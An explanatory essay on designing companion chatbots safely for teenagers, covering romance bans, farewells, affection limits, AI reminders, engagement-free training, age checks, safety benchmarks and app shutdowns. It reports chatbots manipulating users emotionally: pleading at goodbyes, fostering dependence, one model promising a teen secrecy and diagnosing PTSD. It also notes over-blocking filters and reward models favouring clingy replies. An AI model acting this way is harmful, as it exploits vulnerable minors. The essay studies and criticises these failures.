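A developer can ban **romantic role-play with minors** in the model's hidden instructions, train the model to refuse it, or have a second program check each reply before the user sees it. Hidden instructions alone can prevent many failures. Mock and colleagues ran their conversations with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, based on OpenAI's principles, which told the model that the user was 13 to 17 and to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. With the prompt, failures to keep a romantic or sexual boundary fell from 26% to 5%.

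A ban on romance can also block a 16-year-old who just wants a love story about a lighthouse keeper and a sailor. A rule against first-person role-play could still allow the chatbot to write that story in the third person, which seems a fair compromise. Filters also tend to block too much. One teenager quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues left Character.AI because "even hugs started getting blocked". A best-friend persona can plead and sulk as much as a boyfriend persona, so a company that bans romance still has to deal with expressions of need and exclusivity.

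One simple change is to **accept goodbyes at once**. The chatbot treats a farewell as an instruction to end the conversation and sends one short reply without a question, and the app sends no notifications that night. Flourish had no manipulative farewells, which shows that a companion app can do this. The company loses some late-night messages, but many of those were only polite replies or complaints.

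The exception is a goodbye from someone who may be suicidal. The chatbot should then check whether they are safe and direct them to immediate help, even though this prolongs the conversation. In the simulated conversations, however, chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and the teen-aware prompt didn't improve this. A developer would therefore need a separate safety check that takes the whole conversation into account.

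Another possible rule is that the chatbot should never be more intimate than the user. The app could score the affection in the user's recent messages and reject any draft reply that scores higher. For example, if a teenager writes "hey, bad day", the chatbot couldn't call her "my darling".

This would stop the chatbot from leading but not from following. Suppose that Maya and Kai each answer with 10% more affection than they received. Affection then nearly doubles in seven messages, since 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95. If Kai only matches her, it rises only when she writes, so doubling takes about twice as long but still happens. For minors, the rule therefore needs a ceiling as well:

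affection allowed = the lower of the user's affection and a fixed limit.

The limit would have to be below "I love you", or the simulated 14-year-old could have got the chatbot to say it by saying it first. The rule should apply only to claims of affection. Unhappy teenagers may write short, flat messages, and a chatbot that matched their overall warmth would be coldest when they most needed attention. No one appears to have tested such a rule.

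### Encouraging contact with other people

A chatbot can make it easier for a teenager to turn to other people by asking about a particular person and suggesting a small step. For example, "Could you sit with Priya tomorrow?" is more useful than "Reach out to your support network."

Many chatbots stop encouraging teenagers to seek outside help if they resist. Mock and colleagues compared versions of the same conversation in which the teenager accepted or declined outside help. Declining raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the teen-aware prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. A short instruction can apparently keep a chatbot from acting as the teenager's only confidant.

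In another of their conversations, for example, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt told Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no teen-aware prompt, that its suggestions felt like being sent away. Claude apologized and eventually told the teenager that they probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. When the teenager was relieved that nobody had told their parents, Claude answered, "this stays here". The teenager ended up with a chatbot's diagnosis and less reason to talk to their therapist, even though nothing in the conversation was possessive.

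Sending a child to other people is also risky when those people are causing the distress. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated child hinted at distress at home and then sought closeness from the chatbot. Grok called itself "your AI best friend" and didn't return to what was happening at home. DeepSeek V4 returned the child's "I miss you" before qualifying the relationship. A better reply would ask whether the child is safe, then help them think of an adult outside the home.

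### Reminders that the speaker is an AI

Several states require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of guilt among Replika users, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that the reminders could backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper.

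Reminders that a chatbot is artificial may not work. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, teenagers described guilt and grief even though they already knew that their companions were artificial.

They also argue that reminders may hurt people who are already isolated. Someone who turned to a chatbot because nobody else would listen may feel worse when reminded that it isn't a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the topic and is lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. A reminder that the chatbot belongs to a different world could be dangerous for someone thinking that way.

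The warning is reasonable, but neither researcher tested it in the paper. The simulated teenager's remark that the truth was "kind of worse" fits their argument, but a language model wrote it. Honesty doesn't have to drive teenagers away, since the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment still found the transparent chatbot fairly likeable.

The argument is strongest against timed reminders, because an hourly notice could appear just after a boy has written that he hates himself. It is weak against telling users at the start that the chatbot is an AI, and weaker still against answering truthfully when they ask. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves think reminders can be useful in some contexts. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find the best wording and measure how reminders affect emotional dependence. Until that research is done, a company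 that has to send hourly notices could at least keep them short and follow them with a reply to what the user has just said.

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are also a poor substitute for changing its other messages. If Kai says it is an AI and five minutes later says it can't bear to be alone, Maya will probably respond to the plea.

### Memory, notifications and long sessions

An app could remember that Maya has a test on Friday without remembering that she and Kai are a couple. Each conversation would then start with something useful to her rather than the romance. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a study in which users felt valued when a chatbot followed up on a health complaint they had mentioned, so deleting all memory would remove that benefit.

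A chatbot that forgot everything overnight could be unsafe, because it would treat each worrying message as the first. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize danger that emerges over several conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a paper from Drexel University, recommends giving users control over memory, but a teenager deleting embarrassing jokes might also delete warning signs. A company could store safety notes separately from other memories, tell users that it does so, and limit how long it keeps the safety notes.

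Notifications are an easier design choice, because a teenager can ask for a reminder to revise but has little need for a message in which a persona says it misses her. Turning off unprompted messages for minors would reduce return visits somewhat, while removing almost nothing of value to the user.

ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can weaken as a session goes on, which is another reason to keep sessions short. But a strict cut-off might end a conversation just as a user admits something frightening. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest natural stopping points, citing research in which video game players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before leaving. If Maya wants to stop after half an hour, Kai could finish the verse they are writing and save the song.

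All these proposals are based mainly on reasoning. JCOTS found little population-level scientific evidence showing which design features cause emotional harm.

### Training that doesn't reward engagement

OpenAI has committed to optimizing replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That is the right aim, but a company still needs a way to measure benefit.

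Penalizing clingy replies isn't enough. In the invented bedtime example, the reward model scored the clingy draft 0.60, a question about tomorrow's plans 0.45 and a plain goodnight 0.20. Suppose the company subtracts 0.5 from any draft that contains a plea. The clingy draft falls to 0.10, but the question now scores highest, and Maya still stays up. The plain goodnight can score highest only if the company stops counting another message as a success once the user has said goodbye.

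Instead of counting messages, a company could ask some users the next morning whether they were glad they'd had the conversation. The answers would arrive late, most people wouldn't reply, and a chatbot could learn to flatter users into giving good ratings. But the question would give an adolescent who had lost two hours' sleep a chance to say so, which a message count doesn't. The main drawback is commercial, since a company that depends on engagement would have to give up the measure it prefers.

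### Age checks

Rules for teenagers only work if the company can tell which users are teenagers. JCOTS describes three ways to do this: users can state their age, the company can estimate it from their behaviour, or users can prove it with a document.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in December 2025. Unless the system predicts with confidence that a user is an adult, ChatGPT gives them the under-18 version. Adults can then verify their age. This is cautious, but it will inconvenience many adults. If 10% of users were minors, and the system flagged 90% of minors and 10% of adults, it would flag 90 minors and 90 adults among every 1,000 users. Half of the people given the under-18 version would be adults, and ten minors would get the adult version.

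Smaller companies don't have to write their own teenage rules from scratch. OpenAI has published ready-made safety policies that outside developers can use.

### How researchers test chatbots

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, tests how chatbots respond to people who seek companionship. The researchers used 53 detailed posts from a ChatGPT forum to identify the ways users related to the chatbot, such as naming it, confiding in it or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 prompts based on these behaviours. One reads, in part, "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me".

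Each chatbot answers each prompt once. Another model, Qwen-3, then rates the answer as low, medium or high on a list of traits. Some encourage companionship:

- agreeing too readily
- presenting the chatbot as human
- trying to keep the user talking
- setting the chatbot above other people.

Others maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to other people or refusing to play a human. A single answer can do both.

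All four models tested in 2025 encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Gemma-3 answered a message about being truly understood by saying that it "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". The rarest trait was placing the chatbot above other people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when users expressed love or closeness, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users revealed loneliness or distress. A company that tested only romantic prompts would not have found this difference.

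Hugging Face's scoring is open to question because some of the phrases it counts as encouraging companionship are ordinary kindness. Kaffee and colleagues include "I'm really glad to hear" and "I'm here anytime", for example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply to a user who prefers AI to people. ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, which is a good answer. But it also says that it is "really glad" and can be there "anytime", so Hugging Face's standard would count part of the reply as encouraging companionship.

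INTIMA also can't show what happens after the first reply. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that found dependency a persistent difficulty for models, also gives each chatbot only one message. GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed such a test because it refused the first request for "I love you". *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) addressed another of INTIMA's weaknesses, its reliance on one judge, by using three.

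Mock and colleagues' test covers longer conversations, of up to 20 exchanges each. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions. In some versions the teenager accepts help or a refusal, and in others the teenager declines or pushes back. Another language model scores each conversation against 22 safety criteria. Two of these concern the teenager's relationship with the chatbot: whether the chatbot avoids romance or sex, and whether it avoids and reduces emotional dependence. The table shows how often some of the 18 chatbots failed on these two criteria combined.

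| Chatbot | Without the teen-aware prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 48% | 5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 70% | 9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 19% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 14% |
| GLM 5.3 | 64% | 35% |

Each percentage rests on roughly 70 to 110 ratings, so small differences between chatbots mean little. The prompt had a much clearer effect. For most of these models, adding a paragraph of instructions changed the results more than switching to another company's model did.

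For emotional dependence alone, failures across all the chatbots fell from 54% to 15% with the prompt. But "partly met" ratings rose from 42% to 67%, and full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. With the prompt, most chatbots stopped doing the worst things but still didn't do everything the clinicians wanted.

These percentages are also higher than the failure rate of a typical conversation, because a chatbot fails a scenario if it fails any version of it. With nine versions and an independent 8% chance of failing each, it would fail about 53% of scenarios (1 − 0.92⁹). The versions aren't really independent, but the calculation shows how far apart the two rates can be.

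The automated judge agreed with most clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions, though many of these were only about whether a criterion applied. The clinicians often disagreed with each other. They found the simulated teenagers realistic, but the team didn't ask any adolescents. Twenty exchanges can't reproduce six months of nightly chats. The team also tested general models without a persona like Kai, and a devoted persona in the hidden instructions might undo much of the improvement.

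*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika, a real companion app, with simulated users from various risk groups. Harmful replies made up 15.2% of the app's responses, and the worst results concerned eating disorders, drug use and violence. The study therefore provides more evidence about dangerous agreement than about affection, and its personas didn't specifically represent teenagers.

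OpenAI measured the effect of an October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways and got different results. After the update, 97% of the model's replies to emotionally reliant users counted as acceptable in its automated test, up from 50% for the August version, which is a 94% cut in bad replies. The company estimated a cut of about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired replies. The comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so they can't show which method is right, but publishing only the first result would have made the update look much more successful. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. It gave no separate figures for minors.

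A more relevant test would give each chatbot a devoted persona and pair it with a simulated teenager who returns every day for several weeks. It would count expressions of love, need and exclusivity separately, and record how the chatbot responds when the teenager says goodnight, mentions a new friend or asks to chat less.

### Ending access without making it worse

A company can also reduce the manipulation by shutting minors out, but those who are attached to a chatbot then lose it. Replika's users, who were officially adults, experienced a similar loss in 2023. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. At about the same time, Replika removed erotic role-play for its users. Many felt that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and they grieved. The following month, the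 company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s more gradually. It announced the change in late October 2025, limited minors to two hours a day, and then reduced the limit until the chats ended in late November. Namvarpour and colleagues still call the ban sudden, and cite reports of confusion and distress among teenagers. Four weeks is probably enough for someone who chats at weekends, but it is very little for someone like the user in their study who had once spent more than ten hours a day on the site.

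The 318 posts analysed predate the ban but show what to expect. Some teenagers described removed or restricted characters as "gone", or felt they had abandoned someone. But 17 posts described giving up the app because it had become too censored, almost as many as the 18 that mentioned new friends, relationships or other priorities. Restrictions do not address the loneliness that brought many of these teenagers to the app.

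The Drexel team proposes a design framework called CARE:

- **Comprehensive needs.** Designers should expect teenagers to bring loneliness or the loss of a parent to an app that its maker sells as entertainment.
- **Attachment-awareness.** They shouldn't assume that every user has a loving family or good friends to turn to.
- **Respectful empathy.** The chatbot should be supportive without pretending to be human, for example by pointing out that the user kept working on a difficult assignment.
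- **Ease of exit.** Users should be able to stop or cut down on their own terms. In Drexel University's summary, the researcher Afsaneh Razi calls for "off-ramps" that don't feel abrupt or final.

The framework is more useful than a list of banned phrases because it also covers why teenagers come to chatbots and how they leave, but the team hasn't tested a chatbot built on it. The researchers suggest that chatbots encourage users, during everyday conversation, to reconnect with offline life. If the user doesn't know that this is happening, it is still hidden influence, though for a better purpose. Maya could instead tell the app that she wants to see friends more and ask it to remind her.

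Gradual withdrawal also carries a risk, because a company that gives users three months to say goodbye leaves them exposed to the manipulation for that time. The company could instead stop the chatbot's pleas, jealousy and requests for secrecy on the first day, since few users would miss them. It could also stop sexual role-play with minors that day, even if they would miss it. It could then phase out ordinary conversation over several weeks, giving users a clear end date, a way to save stories and chats, and contact details for people who can help.

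When a company closes a companion chat, it should write the last message itself, because a chatbot playing a devoted character might generate a plea for the user to find a way back. The company could say plainly that the chat closes on Friday, that the company made the decision, that nobody is suffering because of it, and that the user has done nothing wrong.
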